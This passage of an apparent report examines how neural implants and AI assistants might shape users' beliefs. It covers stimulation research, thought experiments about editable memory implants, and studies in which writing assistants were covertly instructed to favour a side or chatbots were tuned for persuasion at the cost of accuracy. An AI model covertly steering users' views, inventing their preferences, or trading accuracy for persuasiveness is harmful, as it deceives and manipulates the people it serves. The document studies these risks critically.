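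Ultrasound might one day read the brain without surgery, and Merge Labs includes it in its plans. When neurons fire, more blood flows to them, and ultrasound can map the flow. The startup Aleph argues that ultrasound is better suited to reading thoughts than electrodes are, because thoughts are spread across the brain and a thousand electrodes cover at most 0.001 percent of it. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) shows a detailed picture of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull. Making the picture took a four-minute infusion of tiny gas bubbles, and it doesn't show thoughts. Blood flow also changes slowly. Zhang (2026), reviewing the field, puts the effective time resolution at one to two seconds, during which T15 would get through one or two words and several times as many speech sounds. That is too slow to decode speech sound by sound but might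 be fast enough to follow a mood. Ultrasound systems that both read and alter brain activity are still at the proof-of-concept stage.

### When a chatbot drafts the reply

A provider has limited power to change what a user says if its language model only picks from a list of candidate sentences. Suppose someone asks T15 about a contract, and the two leading candidates are "I can renew" and "I can't renew". If his brain signals barely distinguish them, a small bias in the model could decide which one it picks. The provider couldn't use that bias to make him recommend a brand of car, because no such sentence would be on the list. T15 also knows what he meant and can see the sentence before the synthetic voice reads it out, so he could notice a wrong choice.

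Drafting replies for the user is a bigger step. In July 2024 Synchron, whose implant sits in a blood vessel over the motor cortex, announced a chat feature that used OpenAI's models to suggest replies based on context, including the user's emotion. In an interview carried by NBC San Diego, one of the first users, a 64-year-old man with ALS named Mark, said that instead of typing single words he now got most of a sentence by picking from several replies with one or two clicks. He was impressed by how often they matched what he would have said, including the occasional swear word. He could still speak, and he didn't use the feature every time.

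Synchron says it doesn't share users' brain data with OpenAI. That protects users, but the model needs the content of a conversation to suggest a reply, and the text of someone's messages to his daughters may reveal more about him than his motor signals do.

Neuralink's third patient, Bradford Smith, cannot speak. According to Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan*, he has used the chatbot Grok to draft replies on the social network X. Elon Musk controls the companies behind the implant, the chatbot and the network, so they could in principle affect what Smith reads, which replies he is offered and who sees what he posts. There is no sign that they have misused this position.

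Smith has said that he takes responsibility for what he posts, and that seems a fair answer to who should get the blame for such a message. A minister who signs a letter drafted by an official is in much the same position. But taking responsibility for a message doesn't settle whose thought it expresses. If Mark already knows what he wants to tell his doctor and picks the closest draft, the model has saved him some typing. If he picks the best of four drafts with no particular answer in mind, the model has supplied the thought and he has approved it. He makes the same click in both cases, and he may not be able to say afterwards which it was.

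Some evidence suggests that people's sense of having done something is a poor guide to whether they did it. Nancy Smith, a paralysed volunteer, played simple tunes by imagining a keyboard. Her implant detected her intention hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to press a key, and although it had read her correctly, the piano seemed to her to play itself. Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, wonders whether people who hand over some control might make the opposite error and come to feel that the machine's choice was what they wanted all along.

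Nita Farahany, an ethicist at Duke University, thinks a chatbot could influence a user's beliefs through what the user expresses: "What you express, you incorporate into your identity." Experiments with biased writing assistants give her some support, though participants used ordinary keyboards, not implants. If she is right, the closest anyone can come to putting a belief into a user's head with today's implants is to keep offering the user sentences that express it.

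### Checking the words, and where the software runs

The obvious defence is to let users check and reject the words. T15 had an unusually good interface and cared about accuracy, yet he left most mistakes uncorrected. About 47 percent of his sentences contained at least one mistake, and he corrected 13 percent, or a little over a quarter of the faulty ones. Many of the mistakes were as small as "cat" for "cats", and for part of the period he had no correction tool, so this doesn't mean he would have let a false statement stand. But it does suggest that people correct errors only when they seem worth the trouble.

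The problem is worse when a chatbot supplies the words. *I, Robot?* (2025), a study of AI for people who communicate through devices, points out that someone with limited movement may be able to accept a suggestion quickly, while editing or rejecting it takes disproportionate effort. If a chatbot offers four drafts and all of them agree to a visit, the user may have to spell out a refusal, and a tired user would sometimes agree instead.

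*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) recommends that speech implants show how confident the software is, make it quick to undo a sentence, and let users limit how much the model completes. It also recommends describing a system that paraphrases or predicts as "co-expression" and keeping a clear record of where each word came from. These are sensible measures against honest errors, but they work less well against a provider that wants to mislead, because the provider's software would also produce the confidence score and the record.

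Brain signals don't have to cross the internet if the decoding software runs near the user. T15's decoder, for example, runs on four computers on a cart in his home. In November 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that it would work with the chipmaker Nvidia on compact computers that decode speech beside the user. Paradromics had announced in September that its first participant had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on a live phone call. The current version of the system uses a small Nvidia computer connected to a workstation that runs models locally. The company is aiming for a delay of under 10 milliseconds when the system turns brain signals directly into sound, and under 100 milliseconds when it turns them into text first, but it has not yet reported meeting these targets.

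Local processing is better for direct speech because it is faster. When Cinà sent candidate sentences from London to Jev, the answer took 262 milliseconds, of which only 62 were spent at the provider. No cloud service could meet a 10-millisecond target over that connection. A quarter-second delay hardly matters when choosing among finished sentences, since each one takes several seconds to attempt.

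However, cost is a reason to use the cloud. Cinà estimates that a user who speaks a thousand sentences a day would pay 7 cents a day for Jev, against $43.68 to rent a dedicated graphics processor. This comparison overstates the cloud's advantage, because a user could buy a processor instead, and Card and colleagues trained T15's decoder on a single consumer graphics card. Still, a company that wants to sell cheap, light implants has an incentive to move the language processing to a data centre. Cinà notes that this would pass a user's decoded speech to a third party and fail without a network, and recommends a local or private version for clinical use. Jev's maker has not disclosed the model's size or design, and can change the model at any time.

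Local processing alone doesn't put the user fully in charge, because it also matters who controls the settings and updates. The researchers saved T15's data and used it to train later decoders unless he switched on a "privacy mode", so his privacy depended on that setting rather than on where the computers were. They also updated his software repeatedly, and some updates changed how accurate it was. His interface included a profanity filter that he could turn on or off. The filter is harmless, but it shows that software beside the bed can alter a person's words as easily as software in a data centre.

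### Kozai's case against mind control

All of this concerns reading the brain. To install a belief directly, a device would have to change the brain, and the neural engineer Takashi Kozai thinks the idea of installing beliefs this way rests on a misunderstanding of what stimulation does. *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026) compares the brain to an office building. Normally one office sends a request to another, and the reply makes sense because people in both offices know who asked and why. An electrode puts a charge on the wires that run to every office. People notice the lights flicker and the speakers crackle, but they don't know what it means.

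Kozai draws his evidence from touch and vision. When researchers stimulate the brain's hand area, a person may feel buzzing from one electrode, tapping from the next and cooling from another further away. More current makes the feeling stronger but no more natural. In the visual area, each electrode produces a spot of light or darkness, but the spots don't form a face. Months of work can produce a single smudge that fades in about a minute. Kozai thinks a convincing artificial world would need millions of electrodes, and that implanting them would destroy much of the brain.

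His description of the sensations is persuasive, and it counts heavily against the virtual worlds in the 2019 brain/cloud design. He is less reliable on the state of the field. He says that paralysed people can type about five characters a minute, but the typing implant in the table allows 110. His conclusion that mind control is impossible also goes further than his evidence. He shows that electrodes can't target a particular thought, but a device might still influence beliefs by changing the state a person is in when forming them.

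An engineer also doesn't need to understand the brain's code to find a stimulation setting that works. Shanechi is working towards systems that track the symptoms of a psychiatric illness, stimulate the brain and measure the response, so that doctors can tailor the treatment to the patient. Such software could find by trial and error which pulses lift someone's mood. Doing the same for a belief would be difficult, because the software would first have to measure the belief, and the inner-speech results suggest that current implants can't do this.

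### The strongest evidence on the other side

In 2019 Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues at Columbia University trained thirsty mice to lick a spout when they saw one pattern of stripes and to hold back when they saw another. The researchers had altered neurons in the visual cortex so that the cells lit up when active and fired when a laser hit them. They then looked for cells that could activate the whole group that normally responded to the "lick" pattern. Stimulating just two of these cells could make a mouse lick when the screen was blank, as though it had seen the stripes.

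The study used only a handful of animals, but a group at Stanford published a similar result the same year using different tools, so the finding doesn't rest on one laboratory. It shows that stimulation can target a particular perception if it can single out individual cells. Doing this in a person would require genetically altering neurons, getting light into the brain and recording beforehand which cells respond to what. The mice had already learned what the stripes meant, so the laser triggered their response without teaching them anything.

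Another mouse experiment, from 2019, came closer to creating a belief. Gisella Vetere, Paul Frankland and colleagues in Toronto used light to activate the nerve endings that normally respond to one smell, while also activating pathways that signal either reward or something unpleasant. The mice later approached or avoided the real smell, depending on which pathway the researchers had activated, although they had never smelled it in training. The researchers could create this association without any real experience of the smell because they knew exactly where the smell enters a mouse's brain and which pathways make things feel good or bad. Nobody has a comparable map for a belief such as "my bank is trustworthy".

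The human evidence is weaker and less specific. Deep brain stimulation sends pulses through electrodes deep in the brain, usually to treat Parkinson's disease. Well over 100,000 people have had it, while Scientific American counts roughly 90 who have used an implant to control a device. In 2014 Mariska Mantione, Martijn Figee and Damiaan Denys described a Dutch patient who received it for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never been a great music lover, and his preference was for the Rolling Stones. About half a year into treatment, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought Cash's records and listened to nothing else. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites.

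That on-and-off pattern makes coincidence less likely, but this is one patient, and no one has reproduced the effect. The most likely explanation is that stimulating an area involved in reward made him unusually responsive to music, and he happened to hear Johnny Cash, whom no one had chosen for him to like. A company that controlled both the stimulation and the playlist could increase a user's pleasure whenever a particular singer came on, so it wouldn't need to encode a preference for that singer directly.

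A change in mood can change what a person believes. In another single case, reported in 1999, French doctors switched on one electrode in the brain of a woman with Parkinson's disease, and within seconds she was in despair. She wept and said that life was pointless. She had no history of depression, and the feeling lifted less than two minutes after they switched the electrode off. The electrode apparently caused her to hold a bleak view of her life until the feeling lifted, but the doctors had not chosen that view.

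Magnetic stimulation requires no surgery. A coil held against the head sends pulses that briefly change activity in the outer part of the brain. In 2012, Tali Sharot and colleagues used it on three groups of ten people. People usually revise their expectations more after good news about their risks than after bad news. When the researchers disrupted an area on the left side of the frontal lobe, that difference disappeared because participants gave bad news more weight. Groups this small can easily produce a misleading result.

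In 2016 Colin Holbrook, Marco Iacoboni and colleagues stimulated an area towards the back of the medial frontal cortex in 38 people, half of whom received a sham version. After a reminder of death, those who received real stimulation reported about a third less belief in God, angels and heaven. They were also kinder about an immigrant who had criticised their country. In 2020 Holbrook's group repeated the study with a plan registered in advance. They found the effect on religious belief again, but only after a reminder of death, and did not find the effect on attitudes to outsiders. The evidence for the religious effect therefore comes from one research group. Stimulation probably dampened a defensive reaction that makes people cling to their convictions, so it would presumably also weaken an atheist's convictions if threats made her cling to them.

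### What would count as installing a belief

In the human studies, stimulation changed people's mood, how much they liked something or how readily they accepted information. The content came from a radio, a risk statistic or the person's own life rather than from the stimulation. In mice, researchers have also chosen the content, but only for a simple perception or an association between a smell and a feeling. To install a belief, a device would have to supply a proposition that the person had no other reason to accept.

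An experiment could test for that. Researchers might take four equally plausible statements about something trivial, such as which street a small museum is on, and randomly assign one to each of twelve volunteers. They would stimulate each volunteer's brain in a pattern meant to convey the assigned statement, without presenting it in words or pictures. A day later, with the device off, someone who didn't know the assignment would ask where the museum is. About three volunteers would give the assigned answer by chance. Eight or more would be unlikely to do so by luck, since that would happen in only about one in 360 such experiments. The volunteers should also act on the answer, by setting off towards that street, and be surprised to learn that it was wrong. If a second laboratory got the same result with new volunteers, Kozai's argument would no longer hold.

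Nothing published comes near this. A more modest result could arrive much sooner and would still matter to users of a two-way implant. Researchers could show people a false claim in ordinary words and stimulate their brains as they read it. If those people were more likely to still believe the claim a month later than people who had read it under sham stimulation, a provider could have the language model write its messages and use stimulation to make them more convincing than their reasons deserved.

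## The thought experiment of a memory implant that its maker can edit

A company could change what someone believes without knowing how the brain encodes beliefs, if that person kept some of their beliefs on the company's servers. In *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, the philosopher J. Adam Carter uses this possibility to work out when an edit violates a person's freedom of thought. He gives Otto, the man with the notebook, a fictional implant called the Neuralink Memory-Pro. When Otto learns something he wants in his calendar, he uses a thought command to store it in the cloud instead of in his failing memory. When he tries to recall it, the implant gives him whatever is stored there. Neuralink sells no such device, but Carter wants a clear rule ready in case one arrives.

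Carter accepts the extended mind thesis, so for him an entry in the storage is one of Otto's beliefs even before Otto recalls it. He sets aside people who receive an implant against their will, because laws against physical injury already protect them. Otto asked for his implant, and Carter considers what the company may do to its contents afterwards.

### The condition and its two tests

In the summary of international law that Carter uses, people have a right not to reveal their thoughts, a right not to have them manipulated and a right not to be penalised for them. His condition concerns manipulation. Either of these is enough to violate that right:

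- Something causes a person to acquire "non-autonomous propositional attitudes". Carter calls this *acquisition manipulation*.
- Something causes a person to lose, non-autonomously, propositional attitudes that were otherwise autonomous. Carter calls this *eradication manipulation*.

Propositional attitudes are states such as believing that Paris is the capital of France or wanting to skip dinner. Carter borrows two tests from the philosopher Alfred Mele to identify attitudes that are not autonomous. An attitude meets the first test, bypassing, if the person acquired it in a way that went around her own faculties for thinking and wanting. It meets the second, unsheddability, if she can't easily give it up or even weaken it. An attitude that meets both tests is not autonomous. Suppose a drug makes a man want to gamble. The desire bypassed his faculties, but it fails the second test if he can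 get rid of it by thinking about the rent he owes.

For losses, Carter uses only the bypassing test. The attitude may disappear or weaken, which he calls shedding, or it may survive but have no chance to come into play, which he calls blocking. This clause does not require the loss to be permanent. A company that secretly deleted one of Otto's memories would violate his right even if he could relearn the fact the next day.

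The condition is sufficient for a violation of freedom, but not necessary. Carter says explicitly that planting a belief the person could easily drop might still violate her freedom.

### Four updates

In the first case, a software update adds national and bank holidays to Otto's storage without his knowledge. Carter says this violates the acquisition clause, because Otto used no faculty in acquiring the dates. It would be different if Otto had arranged beforehand for an update to add them.

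The second update adds much more, continually filling Otto's storage with suggestions based on data from his other devices, such as which shops are open late for Black Friday or which war documentary is new on Netflix. The company gives him an impossibly short time to accept or refuse and no further information. He accepts in good faith, and soon he can't tell which plans he made and which the software prompted. This also violates the acquisition clause. Otto exercised some judgement, but Carter argues that denying someone a suitable opportunity to use a faculty is a way of bypassing it.

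Carter contrasts this with the science-fiction series *Almost Human*, in which holograms on buildings show passers-by personalised adverts. A man on his way to a shop is as exposed to tempting material as Otto is, and it influences him. But Carter doesn't count this as either kind of manipulation described so far, because the hologram nudges the man without causing him to accept anything. He can still decide what to think of the advert, whereas Otto finds the suggestion already stored among his own beliefs and plans.

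In the third case, an update deletes entries that are "clogging" the system. These include cancelled plans, and details that the software classes as unimportant and Otto hasn't retrieved for a long time, such as the weather on a particular day in May 2024. The company doesn't properly explain how the software selects them. Carter says this shedding breaks the eradication clause, and that it bypasses Otto's faculties because he lacks an explanation. That can't be quite right, since people also forget the weather without knowing how their brains select what to forget. The update differs from ordinary forgetting because other people chose the rule and could have asked Otto.

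The fourth case involves another invented device, the i-Connect, which looks for connections in Otto's stored information and suggests them to him. It might help him decide whom to trust, or how best to relax. The device doesn't break the acquisition clause, because Otto knows what it does and how. But its suggestions interfere with incubation, in which a solution comes to someone after they have put a problem aside. Otto loses insights he would otherwise have had, although the company never intended this. Carter says the device breaks the eradication clause by blocking.

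This is the hardest verdict to accept, because an insight that never formed isn't obviously an attitude that Otto had and that was then blocked. A talkative colleague can interrupt incubation too, and if losing any thought someone would have had in quieter surroundings counts as a violation of freedom of thought, then ordinary office life violates it. The case does show a real drawback of good suggestions, but Carter doesn't give enough argument for calling that drawback a violation of a right.

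### Can Otto get rid of the holidays?

Carter applies only half of his own test to the holiday dates. He explains how the update bypassed Otto, but he doesn't show that Otto can't get rid of the dates. As Carter tells the story, Otto probably can. If his daughter tells him that Monday is an ordinary working day, he can believe her, and if the storage works like an online calendar, he can delete the entry.

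Carter might reply that Otto can't delete an entry he doesn't know is there. But people hold many ordinary beliefs without thinking about them, and drop them as soon as contrary evidence turns up. Carter would have a better defence if the software restored the holiday at the next synchronisation after Otto deleted it, so that it returned every time he tried to remember his plans. Otto would then have a belief he couldn't easily shed, which couldn't happen with a paper notebook. The second update comes closer to this than the first, because new suggestions keep arriving and Otto no longer knows which entries to remove.

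Even with that detail added, the condition may count some acceptable edits as wrong. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe someone who relies on an app for facts about women's basketball. The manufacturer finds a bug that makes some answers wrong, and fixes it. If the app is part of the user's mind, the manufacturer has replaced some of her beliefs without asking, but she would presumably be annoyed if it had left the bug in place. Clowes and colleagues also doubt that a duty to notify every user would help, because the company would need to know who its users were and how to reach them. That worry seems overstated for an implant, which could show Otto a notice without anyone at the company knowing his name.

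Two researchers quoted by Clowes and colleagues, Vold and Hernández-Orallo, would go further than a notice and forbid any update to such a tool without the user's informed consent. But consent means little if the tool stops working when the user refuses, and an implant without its security updates would be easier for an attacker to edit.

Carter's remark about arranging updates beforehand suggests a solution. When Otto gets the implant, he could tell the company that he wants accurate public holidays, and a correction would then carry out his own decision. This works for narrow instructions. But a general contract clause allowing the company to "improve the service" would also cover the Black Friday suggestions, and Carter is right, in the second case, not to accept such vague consent as permission for them.

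Another solution is to ignore trivial changes. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, applies Carter's condition to a "Cloud-Otto" who keeps his beliefs and plans on a smartphone. Cassinadri treats a negligible change to an app setting as harmless, but holds that a significant change that bypasses Otto's reasoning violates his right to control his own mind. If the change also harms him, by causing distress or damaging an ability, it violates a separate right to mental integrity. Cassinadri judges significance using criteria from the philosopher Thomas Douglas: how many mental states the change affects, how central they are, and how large and lasting the change is.

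By these criteria, a few correct holiday dates hardly matter, but a single false entry saying that Otto's daughter steals from him matters a great deal. This is more sensible than the result of Carter's bare condition. But Cassinadri admits that nobody has found a clear threshold, and a provider could make many edits that are each too small to count.

### If the storage is not part of Otto's mind

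All four verdicts treat Otto's device as part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, think the usual argument for such claims rests on a fallacy. They open by asking why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and attribute this answer to Andy Clark: "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." But a thing doesn't become part of something just by being connected to it. A nerve that makes a muscle contract, for example, isn't part of the muscle. They argue that Otto's use of his notebook, however reliable, can't by itself make it part of his memory.

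Adams and Aizawa hold that thinking must involve states whose meaning doesn't depend on convention. Ink on a page means "53rd Street" because people have agreed on what the marks stand for, but a pattern of activity in Otto's brain has its meaning without any such agreement. Files in an implant would presumably fail this test too, even if the device were inside his skull. Adams and Aizawa add that, on present evidence, brains process information quite differently from gadgets, though they treat this as an empirical claim that could turn out to be wrong.

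In a reply published next to their chapter, Clark points out that a single neuron doesn't think either. He claimed only that a notebook could be part of a larger system that thinks, not that it could think by itself. This answers the joke about the pencil, but philosophers still disagree about which connections are close enough.

Carter's own work with Palermos also creates a difficulty for him. In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), they proposed that a tool is part of someone's thinking only if the tool and the person continuously affect each other while the person carries out a task. They said that phone numbers stored on a SIM card fail this test, as does a shopping list, because the person merely puts information in and takes it out again. Otto's calendar looks much more like the shopping list than like their examples that pass, such as working through a complex calculation with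 pen and paper. Palermos has since written a book, *Cyborg Rights* (2025). According to Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (2026), Palermos allows that Otto's notes may not be genuine beliefs, because beliefs are connected to one another and change together, but he still thinks that Otto's process of remembering extends into the notebook.

If the entries are not beliefs, the holiday update in Carter's example changes Otto's mind only when the implant supplies a date, just as an altered notebook entry would mislead him only when he read it. If he never thinks about that week, the update has no effect on his mind.

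If the device is not part of Otto, deleting an entry would not destroy a belief. It would be more like burning someone's diary, which takes away thoughts that person could have had. The i-Connect case is weakened least, because incubation happens in Otto's brain and the device disrupts it either way.

In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) argues that the danger may be modest even if the extended mind thesis is true. On the most influential version of the thesis, what extends beyond the brain is unconscious or not currently in use, like a stored address, while the processes that matter most to mental integrity are conscious. This is somewhat reassuring, because Otto can still notice that a plan makes no sense. But conscious reasoning uses stored information, so if the stored address is false, Otto can reason carefully and still go to the wrong street.

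### A restaurant pays for a preference

Suppose a restaurant called the Harbour Grill pays the Memory-Pro's maker to send it customers, and the company adds "I like the Harbour Grill" to Otto's stored preferences. On Friday, when he wonders where to take his daughter, the restaurant comes to mind as an old favourite, although he has never eaten there. He could doubt an advert's claim that the food was good, but the stored preference seems to him like a judgement he has already made. People rarely check such judgements because they assume that they know their own tastes.

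The verdict depends heavily on the details:

| What the company does for the money | Under Carter's condition |
|---|---|
| Shows Otto an advert on a wall as he walks past | No acquisition manipulation, because he can ignore it |
| Stores the preference, but he can easily drop it | Bypasses him, but the condition doesn't settle the matter |
| Stores the preference and restores it whenever he deletes it | Breaks the acquisition clause |
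| Lets him recall a good evening at the Harbour Grill, but holds back his memory of an equally good one next door | Breaks the eradication clause by blocking |
| Gives him three true facts about the Harbour Grill and doesn't mention the cheaper restaurant next door | Not covered |

The harm in most of these versions is one disappointing dinner, so they might be acceptable under Cassinadri's threshold. But a provider could sell small preferences like these to thousands of businesses at once.

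A company could store the false preference without an implant. An ordinary assistant that keeps notes about its users could record that Otto prefers the Harbour Grill, and then recommend it "because you like it". The company would be lying to Otto about his own preferences to make money, but it wouldn't have bypassed his faculties completely, because he would read the recommendation and could reject it. A rule such as the EU's ban on manipulative AI might cover this lie without any theory of where the mind ends.

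The case in the last row is more troublesome because it involves no lie. Otto understands the three facts, weighs them and chooses the restaurant, and he can change his mind whenever he likes. The assistant in the mortgage example was similarly selective when it left out the early-repayment fee. Carter's condition doesn't make this acceptable, but it doesn't help explain what is wrong with it either, and his treatment of the hologram suggests that he might call it a nudge. A provider could fully meet his condition and still earn money by choosing which true reasons its users see, which today's assistants can already do.

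The fourth row shows that the condition can handle one kind of selection, in which the company controls Otto's access to his own memories and can block one memory by favouring another. The condition fails when the missing reason is something Otto never knew.

In an Oxford seminar on cognitive enhancement, the philosopher Neil Levy argued that the means of changing a mind are morally irrelevant and that only the effect on the person matters. He was answering Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, who hold that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities and so leave them with less control over the result. On Levy's view, leaving out the fee could be as bad as planting a belief if it left the customer equally unable to judge. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of Levy's principle that depends on the extended mind thesis and substantially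 changes the other version.

Cassinadri's account of control is based on how far a person can question and challenge an influence before it shapes her beliefs. It seems more useful here than bypassing or effects alone. Otto can challenge each fact the company gives him, but he can't challenge its decision to omit a fact unless he knows about that decision. This explains what is wrong with paid selection and why telling him who paid would help. How much an honest adviser may omit would still be an open question.

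### Is tampering with a device an assault?

Carter and Palermos argued in 2016 that the extended mind thesis should change the law of assault. They reason that intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for her mental faculties is assault, and that a well-integrated device can be such a part, so intentionally compromising the device is plausibly assault too. They don't try to prove that a device can be part of a person in this way, and conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

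In one thought experiment, a hacker's malware disables two laptops. One is brand new, while the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings to suit the way he works. The hacker has damaged the first owner's property but, according to the argument, has assaulted the second owner.

Carter and Palermos consider the objection that a laptop is replaceable. They answer that a bionic leg might be replaceable too, and that smashing one would still seem worse than damaging property. They concede that, for now, backups may make the loss of a machine tolerable, but the same problem then arises for the online accounts that hold the backups. If those accounts are part of who people are, companies such as Google and Apple may owe their users much more than the law now requires.

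The argument fits some of a provider's actions better than others. It requires intentional harm, so it wouldn't cover the holiday update or a well-meant tidying of Otto's memories. A paid preference is intentional, but it leaves the implant working perfectly. Carter and Palermos's nearest comparison is Neil Harbisson, an artist born seeing only shades of grey, who has a device attached to his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police officers tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos ask readers to suppose that the struggle had left the device working but with the colours confusingly inverted. An edited memory would mislead Otto in a similar way, though Harbisson, unlike Otto, would probably notice.

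Capriati objects to treating the two kinds of tampering alike. He asks whether anyone is prepared to attach the same legal consequences to manipulating a person through torture and through her devices. The comparison is unfair, because the law already distinguishes a shove from torture. He also observes that most people find it less disturbing when someone reads their phone than when someone reads their thoughts, which is a good reason to doubt that a phone is simply part of its owner. That intuition is weaker in the case of people with dementia or brain damage who rely on a phone as their memory, whom Carter and Palermos discuss near the end of their paper.

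### Paying rent for a memory

Otto owned his notebook, but he would probably have to subscribe to the Memory-Pro. Chalmers is relaxed about dependence on technology. He has written that people would also be at a loss without cars or heating, and that this doesn't make such technologies bad. Stronge, who compared a phone contract to rent on part of one's mind, replies that Google is a private company that keeps making money from people's use of its search engine. He thinks the company is more like a private gas supplier than like heating itself, except that it charges for part of people's ability to think.

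The comparison with Otto's notebook is useful even to someone who rejects the extended mind thesis. For as long as a user subscribes, the Memory-Pro's maker can open the stored memories, raise the price of reading them or insert new ones, whereas the shop that sold Otto his notebook can do none of this. The Harbour Grill's money also gives the company a reason to do so.

Stronge concludes that technologies for basic mental functions such as memory should not be in private hands. He proposes public funding, open standards and cooperative ownership, and points to towns that own their water and electricity supplies. Public ownership might remove the restaurant's influence, but it could give a government the power to edit Otto's memory. Stronge also favours AI systems that run on people's own devices and under their control. That would keep out both the company and the government, but because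 Otto's memory is failing, he would need somebody he trusted to maintain the software.

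## Experiments in which an assistant was secretly given a side

A provider that wanted to change its users' beliefs would need an assistant that could do it without driving them away. Researchers have tested this by building assistants, secretly giving them a side, and comparing people who use them with people who don't. Writing assistants that lean one way shift their users' opinions, and most users don't notice. Chatbots that argue openly are more persuasive than champion debaters. But when a chatbot slipped arguments into people's everyday conversations for eight weeks, opinion moved by only about 1 percentage point. An assistant seems to persuade users only when they are already thinking about the subject and it has enough room to make a full argument.

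### Suggestions that lean one way

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant that continued their sentence in grey text whenever they paused, and they could accept its words with the tab key. The assistant ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The software secretly began each request with an instruction to explain why social media is good or, for another group, bad. The model tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

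People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unassisted group to argue that social media is good. The difference carried over into a survey afterwards, in which 45 percent of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, against 35 percent of the unassisted group. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction on both the arguments and the survey answers, so simply using an assistant can't explain the result.

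Laziness doesn't explain the effect either. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5 percent whole from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task still leaned towards the assistant's side. They leaned that way from their first sentence, which suggests that they weren't gradually persuaded by the assistant's arguments. Jakesch and colleagues think that people may partly infer their opinions from what they write. If so, the same could happen to people whose brain implants draft replies for them.

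Few participants noticed the bias. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant, and 30 percent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. The experiment has two main weaknesses. The researchers didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have made them stick to it, and they surveyed participants only minutes after the writing.

A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in March 2026, dealt with the missing baseline. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments, with 2,582 people, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the assistant's arguments before they started. On a five-point scale, people who received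 suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than people who wrote alone. The suggestions also shifted opinions more than the list did. About 30 percent of users accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions shifted too, though this result is less certain because people selected themselves into that group.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people, who weeks later wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people with a biased assistant moved towards its side, while those of people without one did not change.

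Williams-Ceci and her colleagues also warned some people beforehand that the suggestions would be biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, a member of the team, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. This is evidence against the idea that a disclaimer at the bottom of the screen could protect people. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning beside each suggestion would work better, but nobody has shown that it would. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the participants with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

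It isn't known whether any of these shifts lasted. The researchers also chose the topics and had every participant write several sentences about one of them. Outside an experiment, someone might use a writing assistant for a year without mentioning the death penalty.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In most research on AI persuasion, a chatbot openly tries to change someone's mind in conversation, and the researchers ask for the person's opinion before and after. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest such project, three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

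The chatbots typically moved people by 8 to 12 points on that scale. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

It seemed likely earlier in this report that a provider could use two years of someone's questions to find the arguments she gives in to. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea. They gave some models the person's starting opinion and her reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included facts such as age and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points to an average effect of 8.5. This is good evidence that a basic profile doesn't help much, but weaker evidence about a provider's full records, which might show how she responded to hundreds of earlier answers.

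Instructions and training made more difference. A chatbot told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to fill its replies with facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. The researchers also trained a second model, on about 56,000 conversations, to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models, up from 7.3, but only about 0.6 for the big companies' models. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently were 3.5 points apart.

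A provider controls both and has far more conversations to learn from, but it would have to infer people's opinions from what they wrote, while the researchers could ask them.

The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81 percent of the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when it was told to use facts and 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked could move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to make chatbots more persuasive, because one model was no more convincing when told to invent information. More likely, the persuasive chatbots are less accurate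 because they have to produce many facts and run out of good ones.

This makes it harder to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Someone who receives 22 claims in nine minutes can in principle weigh them, but has about 25 seconds for each.

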